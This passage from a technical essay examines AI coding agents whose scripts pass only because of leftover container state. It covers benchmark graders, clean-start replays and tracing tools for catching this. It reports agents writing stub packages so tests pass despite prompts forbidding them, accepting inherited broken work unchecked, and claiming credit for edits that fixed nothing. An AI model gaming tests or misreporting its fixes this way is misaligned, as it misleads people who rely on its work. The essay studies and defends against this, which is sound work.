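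The word-count script exits with 1 on its first run, so Repo2Run would erase the file the script had just written. The second run would fail in the same way, and the agent would have to correct the order of the steps. With `total.sh`, the agent's `mkdir out` succeeds, so Repo2Run would keep that command and add it to the Dockerfile. The script would then work in any container built from that Dockerfile, but its own text would still lack the step, so it would fail if someone copied only the script to another machine.

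Researchers who use agents to build benchmarks take similar precautions. For *BeyondSWE* (2026), an agent installed packages, compilers and libraries that were often missing from a project's dependency files. The researchers reduced its successful commands to a Dockerfile, built a container from it and ran the tests five times. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026), Patel, Liao and colleagues also had an agent work out the installation commands, then replayed each environment from scratch.

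A complete record can still contain a false repair. Matter gave agents projects that needed a package they had no legitimate way to obtain. Most of the agents wrote a stub, a local stand-in with the package's name but not its function, and the tests passed. This happened in all 16 runs of Qwen3.5 Plus in the SetupX harness when the prompt didn't forbid stubs, and in 15 of 24 when it did. If a harness records the command that writes the stub, a clean replay will recreate the stub and pass. Replay can show only that the recorded steps are enough to pass the tests, so someone still has to judge whether those steps are acceptable.

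### When another agent takes over

An agent often starts work in the state that an earlier agent left behind. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from HerAgent's, measured how this affects the second agent. The team collected 198 cases in which a first agent had declared a task complete but its work failed the benchmark's hidden tests. The second agent received the original request and the state the first had left, but was not told that there had been an earlier attempt or that it had failed.

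The tasks came from two existing benchmarks, and the researchers rebuilt the inherited state differently for each. In DeepSWE, agents must change a code project. For its 165 cases, the researchers saved every change the first agent had made inside the project folder. They then applied those changes to a fresh copy of the original container, where the second agent could see them as uncommitted edits.

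Terminal-Bench tasks can involve the whole machine. For these 33 cases, the researchers replayed the first agent's terminal commands in a fresh environment and saved the resulting state, including any programs that were still running. Some saved states contained running virtual machines.

The two methods preserve different leftover state. If the `total.sh` session had happened in a DeepSWE project, the folder `out` would survive because the saved changes would include `out/total.txt`. But `jq` would be missing because the agent installed it outside the project folder. Terminal-Bench's method would preserve both because it repeats the agent's repairs along with everything else.

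Five agents attempted the same tasks from a clean start and from the inherited state:

| Agent | DeepSWE, clean | DeepSWE, inherited | Terminal-Bench, clean | Terminal-Bench, inherited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 14.3% |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% | 33.3% | 12.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% | 38.1% | 14.3% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% | 71.4% | 36.5% |
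| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% | 42.9% | 20.6% |

Every agent did worse with the inherited work, by 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points on DeepSWE and by 20.6 to 34.9 points on Terminal-Bench. The DeepSWE figures are more reliable because they cover 90 tasks, while the Terminal-Bench figures cover only 21, so one task changes a clean-start score there by almost five points.

The inherited DeepSWE work was usually close to correct, with half of the cases already passing at least 98.4% of the hidden tests. Yet in 58.9% to 88.2% of the failed attempts, depending on the agent, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start. Most of those tests were within the agents' abilities, since the agents passed 72.8% to 88.4% of them when starting clean, compared with 14.4% to 47.7% when starting from the inherited state.

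Li and colleagues call this pattern acceptance bias, in which the agent decides what remains to be done from the earlier work without checking that work against the request. In one case, Gemini-3.8-Flash inherited an encryption feature that failed 11 hidden tests. It reviewed the changes, ran the project's own tests, and submitted the work after 43 steps without editing a file, because the project's tests all passed. The same model had passed all 11 hidden tests when it worked from a clean start.

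These results don't isolate the effect of a missing setup step. The first agent's code was also wrong or incomplete, and the success rates don't separate the effect of that code from the effect of leftover packages or files. The way the agents failed is still relevant to a script like `total.sh`. If a second agent inherited a container with `out` and `jq` already in place, the script would pass the first time that agent ran it. If the agent relied on that result as readily as Gemini-3.8-Flash relied on the project's tests, it would deliver the script with the step still missing. SWE-Residual did not test this situation, because all of its cases began with work that failed the hidden tests.

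## Why ordinary checks miss the error

People and agents often rerun a failing script until it passes and then stop. They therefore accept any script that passes at least once in the attempts they give it. This includes scripts that fail on the first run and pass on the second, as well as scripts that pass on the first run but would fail on the second, since no one runs those again.

Rerunning a script is a sensible response to a brief network failure, and the log of a script that fails and then passes looks just like the log of a download that recovers. Rerunning also gives scripts that fail at random more chances to pass. If each run passes with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one pass in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A script that works only 30% of the time has an 83% chance of passing at least once in five runs.

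Waiting for two successes in a row would catch a script that passes and then fails, but not an idempotent script that fails and then passes, because its first run creates the missing file and later runs keep passing.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, found that agents writing new features similarly stopped once their own tests passed, even though those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. They gave ten models 280 chains of 20 coding requests, drawn from the histories of real Python projects. Each request opened a new conversation on the code left by the previous one. Hidden tests checked the code after each request, but the agents never saw the results. Depending on the model, agents completed 66% to 84% of the individual requests, but on average only 51% of the chains ended with every hidden test passing.

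Agents rarely went back to fix a mistake once they had moved on. At the next request, the models repaired 8% to 30% of the newly failing tests unprompted, compared with 28% to 60% after a message that verification had failed. Restarting on the same code without that message did not help. Review by another agent could not replace an outside test, because the models judged finished work correctly only 53% of the time.

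Cuadron and Gupta trace these failures to broken existing features, missing parts of the request, wrong logic and trust in the agents' own tests, but do not list leftover state as a cause. Their results support the point about when agents stop, but don't show how often an agent accepts a script that fails at first and passes when rerun.

### Credit for the wrong edit

An agent may also edit the script between two runs. If leftover state then makes the second run pass, the edit appears to have fixed the problem. Here is how that could happen with the word-count script from the first section, saved as `count.sh`:

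| Step | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | runs `sh count.sh` | `cache/words.txt: No such file or directory`; exit code 1 |
| 2 | changes `wc -l cache/words.txt` to `wc -l ./cache/words.txt` | |
| 3 | runs `sh count.sh` | `2 ./cache/words.txt`; exit code 0 |
| 4 | reports that it has corrected the file path | |

Both paths lead to the same file, so the edit changes only the name that `wc` prints. The second run passes because the first one created the file. But the script and the state both changed between the runs, and the session tried only two of the four combinations:

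| | Clean start | State after the first run |
|---|---|---|
| Original script | fails (step 1) | would pass |
| Edited script | would fail | passes (step 3) |

The first run left behind only the `cache` folder, so deleting that folder restores the original state. The edited script then fails as the original did, which shows that the edit fixed nothing.

Running the original script with the folder in place is less informative. It would pass, which would show that the leftover state was enough by itself, but it wouldn't show whether the edit works. Suppose the agent had instead made a real fix by moving the `wc` line below the line that writes the file. The log would still show a failure, an edit and a success, and the original script would still pass with the folder in place. Only running the edited script from a clean start distinguishes the real fix from the useless one.

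*BootstrapAgent* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that guards against this mistake while an agent writes setup scripts for a software project. The harness reuses one container during repairs, because repeating the whole setup after every small change would be slow. Once the scripts work there, it runs them in a fresh container to make sure they didn't succeed only because of cached packages, generated files or other leftovers from earlier runs.

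A successful replay doesn't show that every edit was necessary. BootstrapAgent keeps commands that have survived earlier checks unless the log contains direct evidence that they caused a failure. If an agent adds a useless command and later adds the necessary one, the replay passes with both in the script.

*FACET* (2026), a system that generates terminal tasks for agents, completely rebuilds a task after every repair and never accepts one from a container that it modified while debugging. It also requires the task's tests to fail on the untouched starting state. Otherwise, the tests might pass because of something that was there before any agent began.

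### Tests that supply the missing item

A test can hide a missing step simply because it runs in the folder where the agent worked. A test that starts in an empty folder can hide one too, if its fixture (the code that prepares what a test needs) creates the missing item. This Python test checks `total.sh`, the script from the previous section that needs a folder named `out` and never creates it:

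```python
import shutil, subprocess

def test_total(tmp_path):
    shutil.copy("total.sh", tmp_path)
    (tmp_path / "data.json").write_text('{"total": 7}')
    (tmp_path / "out").mkdir()
    subprocess.run(["sh", "total.sh"], cwd=tmp_path, check=True)
    assert (tmp_path / "out/total.txt").read_text() == "7\n"
```

The testing tool provides `tmp_path`, a new empty folder, for each run. The line that writes `data.json` is legitimate because that file comes with the task. The next line does work that the script should do, though it looks just as harmless. The test passes on any machine with `jq`, including one where the script fails when run by itself.

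Which errors a check can find depends on where it runs and what it runs. Suppose an agent runs each of the following scripts until the script passes or the agent gives up. A grader, the program that decides whether the work is acceptable, then checks the result in one of three ways. All the scripts are deterministic, and the fail-then-pass script is idempotent.

| Delivered script | Grader only reads the output | Grader runs the script in the agent's container | Grader runs the script once from a clean start |
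|---|---|---|---|
| Passes twice | passes | passes | passes |
| Fail-then-pass | passes | passes | fails |
| Pass-then-fail | passes | fails | passes |
| Fails twice, but works after the agent's own commands (`total.sh`) | passes | passes | fails |
| Fails twice and works nowhere | fails | fails | fails |

Running the script in the agent's container exposes a pass-then-fail script, which succeeds only once, because the agent has already run it. This check misses both scripts that depend on leftover state. A single run from a clean start catches those two but doesn't distinguish them from a script that works nowhere, and it misses the pass-then-fail script.

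### Where benchmarks run their graders

Terminal-Bench, the benchmark of command-line tasks, has changed its approach, and the tests in version 2.0 "verify the final container state", according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*. Li and colleagues, who used version 2.1 for SWE-Residual, describe its tests the same way. Checking the final state is right when the agent has to deliver the machine itself. For example, a tutorial from Harbor, the framework the Terminal-Bench team built for running such tasks, requires a pair of login keys in a particular folder, and the tests check that the files exist and have the right permissions and format. A script containing the agent's `ssh-keygen` command would stop on its second run at a prompt about overwriting the keys, but the task doesn't require a script.

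When the agent delivers a script, the same arrangement hides the script's dependence on leftover state. Tests that only read the output cannot reveal the problem if the script worked for the agent at least once. Tests that rerun the script can catch one that works the first time and then fails, but not one that fails first and then works, or `total.sh`.

Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench has used separate containers for the agent and the grader, and it copies selected files from the agent's container to the grader's. The stated reasons are to block many ways of cheating and to allow regrading when the tests change. The version 4.0 announcement describes fixes to 19 tasks but no return to the shared container.

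Grading in a separate container reveals leftover state only if the grader runs the script. If its tests only open `out/total.txt` and compare the number, `total.sh` passes even when the container is new. Preparing the container to receive copied files can also supply the missing folder. According to Harbor's *convert-separate-verifier*, a set of instructions for agents that convert Terminal-Bench tasks to separate grading, the grader's container must already have the parent folder of every file it receives. If the grader receives `out/total.txt` and then runs `total.sh`, the folder that the script does not create is already there.

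Other researchers may grade the same tasks differently. *Veritas* (2026) has a model write new graders for Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks and runs them inside the container that the agent used. The prompt that *Terminal-World* (2026) uses to generate tests also specifies that they run in the agent's sandbox, and it warns against assuming a restart. Readers therefore can't tell from a benchmark's name alone where a check ran.

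In BOBA, the agent works through all 20 requests in one container, while the grader runs in another and receives only the project's git history, the record of the agent's committed changes. Code that needs an uncommitted file therefore fails the hidden tests if they run it, but a generated file still reaches the grader if the agent commits it. The hidden tests could also miss a fail-then-pass error if an earlier test created what a later one needed, as the state-setters in the first section do. If no test does this, a single grading run catches a fail-then-pass program but can't distinguish it from one that always fails, and it misses a program that works only the first time. BOBA also prevents some leftover state because its containers are offline and their dependencies are frozen, so an agent can't download a tool such as `jq`.

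In *CodeMidas*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) built 5,545 training tasks by removing working features from existing projects and asking an agent to write them again. Before accepting a task, they ran its tests in six fresh containers. The tests had to fail in the two containers without the feature and pass in the four with the original version restored.

All six runs are first runs, with nothing carried over from an earlier one. If the original feature worked only after an earlier run, it would fail four times and the task would be rejected, but a feature that worked only once would pass all four times. The repeated runs mainly screen out random failures, and they miss many of those. Code that fails 10% of the time passes four runs in a row 66% of the time.

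The six containers test the task, not an agent's solution. Ye and colleagues add the hidden tests for the solution only when grading begins. If they run those tests in the container where the agent worked, anything the agent left there can still help the code pass.

BootstrapAgent produces a set of setup scripts, so running them from a fresh container is the appropriate test. The setup commands, a set of diagnostic checks and a short verification command must all pass. This replay catches scripts that fail at first and pass when run again, and scripts that relied on commands the agent ran itself, but the result doesn't distinguish either kind from a script that never works. A setup script that works only once still passes. Separate checks reject scripts that hide failures, as well as repairs that replace a real test with something trivial, such as printing a version number.

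Fu and colleagues report that BootstrapAgent's scripts passed the replay for 197 of 212 projects. That total doesn't show how many of the other 15 projects had scripts that worked in the reused container, so it doesn't measure how often scripts succeeded by accident.

A fresh container can still hide the error if someone loads the old state into it. In the study of agents that faked missing packages, Matter tested each agent's final container state in a fresh container with no network. Transferring the state this way normally ends running processes and clears shell settings, but keeps files and installed packages. Matter needed the fake package to be present to test whether it worked. But `total.sh` would pass there because `out` and `jq` would still exist. The same problem can occur when a fresh container mounts a project folder from outside, unless someone also restores that folder to its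 original state.

### Sound work that a fresh grader fails

A grader that starts clean can also reject correct work because it lacks something the agent was allowed to use. When Harbor (2026) introduced separate grading, it warned that the grader receives only copied files, not other container state such as running processes. An agent might configure a database as asked and still fail because the database stopped before grading began. Harbor therefore recommends the shared container when tests need to inspect installed tools or services.

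Packages pose a similar problem. Agents in Terminal-Bench 3 have internet access and full control of their container, so they can install any package unless a task forbids it. If the grader runs their code without those packages, correct code fails. Harbor's conversion instructions solve this by adding a sentence to the task that tells the agent to list its Python and system packages in named files. The grader's container then installs the listed packages. The instructions forbid agents from supplying an arbitrary setup script instead, because it would run with the grader's privileges and could be used to cheat.

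The added sentence also makes clear who is at fault when the code fails. If the instructions require the agent to list its packages and it leaves out `jq`, its code depends on leftover state and should fail. Without that sentence, the failure could be the grader's fault, because the agent had no reason to think an installed package would disappear.

Moving some tasks to a fresh container changes what they measure. For example, if an agent has to repair a live service, the grader could start a new copy from the agent's configuration files. The task would then test whether those files can rebuild the service, and an agent that had repaired the original by hand could fail. Harbor instructs the converting agent to ask the task's author before making such a change. The agent must also run a reference solution through the converted task, which should reveal whether the copy is missing a file that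 the solution needs.

Saving the agent's files makes some grading mistakes reversible. Terminal-Bench can correct an overly strict test and regrade the saved work without running the agent again. If a file needed for grading was never saved, the agent has to repeat the task.

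## Detection by clean starts and repeated runs

To find out whether a script depends on leftover state, someone has to run only that script, more than once, from starting states that they control. The following procedure extends the two-run model from the first section:

1. Prepare a container that holds only the delivered script and what its instructions require. Save it as s₀.
2. Start a copy of s₀ and run the script. Record the outcome o₁ and the state s₁.
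3. Run the unchanged script again in the same container, as a new process. Record o₂ and s₂.
4. Compare o₁ with o₂, and s₁ with s₂.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 in two more copies of s₀.
6. Run the script from other starting states, including a saved copy of the container where the agent finished its work.
7. For each command in the script, start another copy of s₀, stop the script just after that command, and then run the whole script from the beginning.

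The outcome should include whether the script produced the right output, because an exit code of 0 doesn't guarantee that it did. For example, the script that created its `done` marker too early exits with 0 on its second run without ever writing `result.txt`.

### Why both comparisons are necessary

The examples here are the word-count script from the first section and this one, `users.sh`, which adds a customer to a database. Its instructions include installing the database program `sqlite3`.

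```sh
#!/bin/sh
set -e
sqlite3 shop.db 'CREATE TABLE IF NOT EXISTS users (name TEXT)'
sqlite3 shop.db "INSERT INTO users VALUES ('Ada')"
```

Steps 2 to 4 give these results:

| | Word-count script | `users.sh` |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome of run 1 | fails | passes |
| Outcome of run 2 | passes | passes |
| State after run 1 | a file with two words | one row for Ada |
| State after run 2 | the same file | two rows for Ada |
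| Do the outcomes differ? | yes | no |
| Do the states differ? | no | yes |

Comparing only outcomes would miss the duplicate row. The word-count script's first run already leaves everything in its final form, so its failure would go unnoticed if only states were compared.

Some everyday tools check the state indirectly. Molecule tests scripts for Ansible, which sets up servers much as Puppet does. According to Ansible's *FAQ* for Molecule, Molecule applies the script twice and reads Ansible's report of how many things changed the second time. If a custom command adds a row but reports no change, Molecule can't detect the new row.

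### What one clean run finds

Many harnesses stop after step 2. HerAgent, for example, finishes by running the saved setup scripts once in a fresh container. Even a single run can expose many errors. In *BenchMeUp* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2026), agents built test cases for software-engineering benchmarks, typically a buggy program with scripts to build and test it. At each stage, the harness copied the agent's files into a fresh container and ran the scripts there.

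Of the 198 cases that the agents completed, 108 (55%) had failed at least one of these replays. In 82 of the 170 total failures (48%), a build relied on state left in the agent's container, and in another 47 a test script failed in the replay environment. The harness sent each failure back to the agent and accepted the case only after a successful replay.

This is direct evidence that agents submit scripts that depend on leftover state. But the 82 are failed submissions, and several could come from the same case. The count also excludes 134 candidates that the agents dropped, and one inexpensive model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did most of the construction work. Bouzenia and Pradel don't report whether any of the failed scripts would have passed on a second run, so the 82 could include scripts like the word-count script, scripts like `total.sh`, or both.

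### Adding and removing leftover state

Once `total.sh` has failed from a clean start and passed in a copy of the agent's final container, the next step is to find out which leftovers it needs. This can be done by removing them one at a time from the agent's container. The script fails without the folder `out` and fails without `jq`, so it needs both. Adding leftovers one at a time to a clean container would make both seem unnecessary, because the script still fails when it has only one of them.

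A script may also need running programs, which an ordinary snapshot does not save. Li and colleagues preserved them in SWE-Residual with a tool called CRIU. Before using a restored state, they checked that an agent could run commands in it and that the grader could return a result. Without these checks, a failure caused by a damaged snapshot could be blamed on the script.

### Separating state from chance

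To see how often luck alone produces a failure and then a pass, suppose a script doesn't depend on leftover state at all, but each run fails with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The chance of a failure followed by a pass in one fresh container is

0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, or 16%.

The chance of the same pattern in all three of three containers is

0.16³ ≈ 0.004, or 0.4%.

A deterministic fail-then-pass script shows the pattern in every trial, so seeing it in three out of three trials is good evidence that the script depends on state. Seeing it in one out of three is weak evidence, because a script with a 16% chance of showing the pattern at random in each trial would show it at least once in three trials with probability 1 − 0.84³, or 41%.

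If the runs are independent and equally likely to fail, the probability of a failed run followed by a successful one is p(1 − p), where p is the failure rate. That rate is usually unknown, but the product is at most 0.25, reached at p = 0.5, so chance produces the pattern in all three containers at most 1.6% of the time. Chance results can still mislead someone who tests many scripts. Among 1,000 scripts that each fail at random 20% of the time, about four would show the pattern in all three containers.

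The calculation does not hold if the runs share a cause of failure. If all three containers start during a network outage and the second runs happen after it ends, the script will fail and then pass in all three. To check for this, someone can do a control run in another copy of s₀ as soon as the second run passes. If the script fails there, leftover state probably made the difference, and if it passes, the earlier failure probably had an external cause, such as the outage.

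Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, draws the same distinction in statistical terms. A test is flaky through non-determinism if its outcomes are independent and come from the same probability distribution. It is flaky through statefulness if one run affects the next, or if something outside changes the odds between runs. Böhme suggests a statistical test to tell the two apart, but two runs are far too few for it. Böhme's proposed remedy for statefulness, restoring exactly the same state before every run, is more practical here.

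One repeat may not be enough to show whether the order of the tests caused a failure. *iDFlakies* (Lam, Oei and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool that runs Java tests in different orders to find those whose result depends on the order. When a test failed in a new order, the tool ran that order again. It attributed the failure to the order if the test failed again and still passed in the original order. A later recheck showed that this was wrong for 29 tests, which could also pass in the failing order. A test with a time limit, for example, can fail twice in a row because the machine is busy both times. To save time, the tool rechecked only 20% of the later failures of tests it had already classified. Lam and colleagues recommend rechecking all of them when machine time is available.

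A busy machine also affected *FDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents configure software deployments. Some checks of the reference solutions failed while other work was overloading the machine, then passed on an idle one. Repeated runs may also use different files. *FDE-Bench* replayed the reference solutions for 30 tasks three times each, but for 23 tasks the task files differed between the first replay and the other two, so only 67 of the 90 runs were repeats of the same test. Storing a fingerprint of the script and the checker with every result makes such changes detectable.

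Repeating runs to rule out chance can turn into rerunning until something passes. *SWE-Prometheus* (2026), a benchmark in which agents improve a project's engineering practices, has a rule against this. It allows a retry only when the infrastructure fails, for example when a container does not start or the grader crashes. The original record stays in the archive, with the reason for the retry.

### Which differences to ignore

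The states s₁ and s₂ are almost never identical. A second run changes modification times, and it may also add dated lines to a log or give temporary files random names. A check that counted all these differences would report nearly every script as non-idempotent.

*FACET* standardises timestamps, generated identifiers and the order of items before its graders judge a final state, unless the task makes one of them a requirement. This exception matters for programs such as the build tool `make`, which compares modification times to decide which files to rebuild. A script that calls `make` can therefore behave differently when only a timestamp has changed.

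*A Dataset of Reproducible Flaky-Test Failures* (Rafi, Sumon and colleagues, 2026) describes a false alarm caused by a timestamp. A test in the Java library Apache Commons Collections wrote the same comment with two functions and compared the results. Each result included the time to the nearest second, so the test failed whenever the clock moved to a new second between the two writes. Rafi and colleagues made it fail every time by inserting a two-second pause. The library's developers had fixed the test by comparing only the number of lines and the first line, which holds the comment.

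Keeping the number of lines was sensible, because a check that ignores too much can miss a real fault. If `users.sh` gave every row a random ID, a check should ignore the IDs but still count the rows. Similarly, if a script leaves a new randomly named file on each run, the check should ignore the names but still detect that the number of files is growing.

Step 5 of the procedure helps to identify harmless differences because it produces several copies of s₁, each after one run from the same s₀. Differences between those copies cannot come from rerunning the script. Background programs also cause differences. Hanappi and colleagues excluded these by recording which files each step of a setup script accessed and comparing only those files.

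### Running every test twice

To find tests that pass and then fail, Wei and colleagues ran each test twice in a row in one process, so the second run started with whatever the first had left in memory. They confirmed each case by running the test alongside a copy of itself and inspecting the code by hand.

The study found 223 such tests (about 0.6%) among 40,019 tests in 127 Java test suites, and 122 of them were in one suite. It found 138 (about 0.4%) among 34,446 tests in 1,006 Python projects. All the projects already had known flaky tests, so the rates may be lower in other projects.

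Wei and colleagues compared three modes of running Java tests: one process for each test, one for each test class, and one for the whole suite. In every mode, each test ran twice in a row.

| What shares a process | Tests found | Missed because they failed both times | Missed because they passed both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 223 | 0 | 0 |
| All tests in a class | 212 | 8 | 3 |
| The whole suite | 210 | 10 | 3 |

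The tests that failed both times failed because an earlier test had already changed the state they needed. The three that passed both times belonged to one project and had the same fault. In one of them, the setup code added five users to a database and the test checked that there were five. The program saved the database to disk only when the process ended, so a second run in the same process started with an empty database. A typo in a folder name kept the setup code from deleting the saved copy.

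Running each test in its own process exposed the fault because an earlier process had left that copy behind. Wei and colleagues did not clean the disk between runs because that would have taken too long. Two runs in a single process on a clean disk would have passed. For scripts, step 3 therefore calls for a new process in the same container, which also lets the first run save its data.

The most thorough mode was also the slowest, typically taking 8.4 times as long as running the whole suite in one process. For one part of the Spring Boot project, it took about 41 hours instead of six minutes. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend running the whole suite twice occasionally and isolating only new or changed tests.

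Wei and colleagues also proposed fixes to the developers. Of the 361 tests, 42 had disappeared or no longer had the fault in the latest version of their project. The researchers fixed 268 of the other 319. By publication, developers had accepted 192 fixes and rejected six, and 70 were pending. One project accounts for 120 of the accepted fixes. Excluding that project, developers had accepted 72 of 148. Some developers who rejected fixes thought that the leftover state could affect only the test that had created it. Another developer closed a proposal, then accepted it after the researchers explained how to reproduce the failure and why it mattered.

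All of these results concern tests that pass and then fail, whereas a script that needs its own earlier run fails and then passes. Wei and colleagues could have used the same pairs of runs to measure how often a pass follows a failure, but they did not record it.

### Restarting after every step

Two complete runs cannot reveal a fault that appears only when a run stops partway. In 2013, Hummer and colleagues looked for such faults in setup scripts for Chef. They described a machine's state as a list of properties. In their example, port 22 is open and two services are running. A task then installs the MySQL database, which opens port 3306 and adds MySQL as a third running service.

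Their tool draws a graph in which each node stands for a set of possible states and each arrow for a task that leads from one to another. It then adds arrows for restarts, limits how often a task may repeat, and turns every path through the graph into a test case. For a script with four tasks, there are five paths:

```text
a1 a2 a3 a4
a1 | a1 a2 a3 a4
a1 a2 | a1 a2 a3 a4
a1 a2 a3 | a1 a2 a3 a4
a1 a2 a3 a4 | a1 a2 a3 a4
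```

The bar marks the point where the script starts again. The last line is the ordinary two-run test, and the three above it correspond to step 7 of the procedure. Each test case ran in a fresh container, and the tool recorded the state before and after every task.

Hummer and colleagues tested 298 package versions this way, drawn from 161 different packages. In 3,671 test cases, they found 263 non-idempotent tasks in 92 of the 298 versions (31%). Of those tasks, 90 were custom scripts, and the rest used Chef's built-in operations, such as starting a service or installing a package.

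The Tomcat script described earlier, in which a restart could fail because a file had changed owner, shows why the extra paths are useful. Only two of its 23 test cases failed, the ones that restarted the script after step 21 or step 22, so running the whole script twice would not have revealed the problem.

Recording the state after every task also exposed conflicts that are not visible at the end of a run. In a package that sets the time zone, one task writes "UTC" to a file and the next replaces it with "Etc/UTC". Every complete run ends with the same file, even though the two tasks overwrite each other's work each time.

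Hanappi and colleagues found another fault of this kind in a Puppet module for the GlassFish application server. Users had downloaded the module more than 12,000 times. If a run stopped after unpacking the software but before installing it, the next run tried to unpack it again. The unpacking program prompted for confirmation before replacing the existing files, received no answer and reported an error.

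As with Wei and colleagues' study, the count of 92 doesn't measure fail-then-pass scripts, which can meet Hummer and colleagues' definition of idempotence.

### Costs and blind spots

Repeated runs and state comparisons take time. Hummer and colleagues' tests used 44 days of processor time, about 18 of which were spent mainly on recording and comparing states. They finished in roughly five days by running up to 20 containers at once. They also excluded unsuitable packages, including one that downloaded a 700-megabyte system image.

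The time needed to test a single script depends mostly on the number of interruptions. If a script has 20 commands that take 30 seconds each, two runs in each of three containers take an hour. Step 7 adds 20 complete runs, or 200 minutes, even if the tester saves the container after each command to avoid repeating the earlier ones. It may therefore be reasonable to interrupt the script only after commands that change something.

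External services are harder to handle because a fresh container does not reset them. Suppose a script uploads a file to an online storage folder before it creates that folder. In the first container, the script fails on the first run and passes on the second. In the other two, it passes both times because the folder now exists on the remote server. Someone who expected the same pattern in all three containers would dismiss a real fault as chance. Replacing the service with a local copy inside the container avoids this if the copy behaves like the original.

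External services can also change after a successful test. Bouzenia and Pradel found that existing tools could not use seven of their 196 packaged cases, although all had passed in fresh containers. The causes included build files that had disappeared from the internet and incompatible versions of `pip`, Python's package installer. Storing downloads outside the containers, as Hummer's and Hanappi's teams did to save time, could hide a file's disappearance because the stored copy remains available.

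Even when testers control every service, they can't test all starting states. If ten files or packages might each be present or absent, there are 1,024 combinations, before counting different versions of each. Testers have to choose the states that users are most likely to have, and they will miss a dependency that matters only in some other state unless someone finds it by examining the script. Step 7 also stops the script only between commands, so it doesn't test what happens when a download ends halfway and leaves a partial file. Comparing states only at the end misses brief disturbances, such as the interrupted router connection in *NetAgentBench*.

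## Detection by tracing and static analysis

A script that fails from a clean start may lack more than the failure shows. Tracing records what a script uses as it runs and can identify the missing items from a single run. Static analysis examines a script's text without running it, so it can cover many starting states at once.

### Tracing a single run

A program makes a system call, which is a request to the core of the operating system, to open, create or delete a file. On Linux, the `strace` tool can record these calls for a script and every command it starts. The simplest check is to search the record for any path the script tries to read before creating it.

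Here is the word-count script with an optional settings file:

```sh
#!/bin/sh
[ -f settings.sh ] && . ./settings.sh
wc -l cache/words.txt || failed=1
mkdir -p cache
printf 'alpha\nbeta\n' > cache/words.txt
exit ${failed:-0}
```

Starting from an empty directory, a simplified trace looks like this:

| Call | Path | Result | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| look up | `settings.sh` | missing | yes |
| open for reading | `cache/words.txt` | missing | yes |
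| create folder | `cache` | works | no |
| create file | `cache/words.txt` | works | no |

The alarm for `cache/words.txt` is correct, because the script needs that file and creates it too late. The alarm for `settings.sh` is false, because the script loads the settings only if they exist and works without them. Exit codes don't distinguish the two cases, since both `wc` and the test for `settings.sh` return 1.

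A narrower rule would flag a missing path only if the same run creates it later. This would remove the false alarm, but it would also miss the folder `out` in `total.sh`, which the script never creates. It would still flag some correct scripts, such as one that checks for a file, downloads it if it is missing, and then uses it.

Tracing a run that passes is often more useful. If a path was missing during that run, the script evidently didn't need it. The tester can ignore those paths, list the ones that the script used without creating, and subtract everything in the clean start. For `total.sh` in the agent's container, the main entries are:

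| Used but not created by the run | In the clean start? | Leftover state? |
|---|---|---|
| the shell | yes | no |
| `data.json` | yes | no |
| the folder `out` | no | yes |
| the program `jq` | no | yes |

This run reveals both missing items. A trace from a clean start would reveal only the folder, because that error comes first.

The list can still contain things the script doesn't need. For example, if the agent created an optional settings file by hand, a script that loads it will trigger an alarm. The tester can check each alarm by removing the file and rerunning the script, which takes one extra run per alarm rather than one per file in the container.

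Comparing names also misses files from the clean start that the agent later edited. *Bomfather* (2025) describes a tool that records each file opened while a program is being built, along with a fingerprint of its contents. Comparing such fingerprints with those of the clean start would reveal the edits.

ReproZip packages scientific computations so that other people can repeat them. According to its documentation, its tracer works on any command and, on many Linux systems, identifies the installed package each file came from, which would reduce `jq` and its libraries to a few entries. But ReproZip defines an input as a file that a run only reads, so it would not count `cache/words.txt`, which the script reads and then writes, as an input. Finding the error requires the order of the calls as well as a list of files.

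ReproZip's bundle also contains the software that the traced run used, so `total.sh` could find `jq` on another machine even though nobody had added the installation step to the script or its instructions.

### What a trace can miss

Vangala and Malik traced projects written by coding agents to find out which packages they load, and compared these with the packages that the agent had declared and those that the package manager had installed. Comparing with the declared list alone can produce false alarms. In their example, a project declares only `pandas`, a Python package for data analysis, and the package manager installs five more packages that `pandas` needs, including `numpy`. A trace would show `numpy` loading although the project doesn't declare it, but the project would still work on a clean machine.

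A trace covers only the recorded run. If a script uses `jq` only for large files, tracing it on a small file won't reveal the dependency. Interactive programs have the same problem. According to ReproZip's documentation, different input may require files that the bundle lacks.

A trace of file operations also misses some of the state a script depends on. If a script needs a database row left by an earlier run, the trace may show only that the script opened the database file. Finding a missing environment variable requires a separate record of the variables and where the script uses them.

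### False alarms in shared state

Research on flaky tests shows that monitoring can produce many false alarms. Wei and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Gyori and colleagues monitored the memory and files that tests share. Their tool flagged tests that changed this shared state, whether or not the change made another test fail. The researchers inspected all 575 candidates by hand and discarded 381 (66%) because they could not reasonably cause trouble. Some changed values that other code could reach only by bypassing the program's normal interface.

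Gyori and colleagues fixed none of the 194 remaining candidates. Wei and colleagues used this experience to argue for running each test twice and reporting only those that pass and then fail. A test that has already failed gives developers a clearer reason to make a change.

The 66% figure doesn't apply directly to a search for paths that a script reads too early, because Gyori and colleagues looked for tests that changed shared state, not tests that needed state they had not created. But both methods have the same weakness, because using shared state is much more common than depending on it in a harmful way.

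Ignoring whole categories of files reduces alarms but can hide real faults. *TomasuLLM* (2026) describes a system that runs some of an agent's commands ahead of time. To decide whether it can reuse a result, the system records the paths that a command read, wrote, or looked for but did not find. It then discards accesses to `/tmp`, the usual folder for temporary files. If a search for leftover state did the same, it would miss a script that relied on an installer that an earlier run left in `/tmp`.

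### Comparing a trace with the declared order

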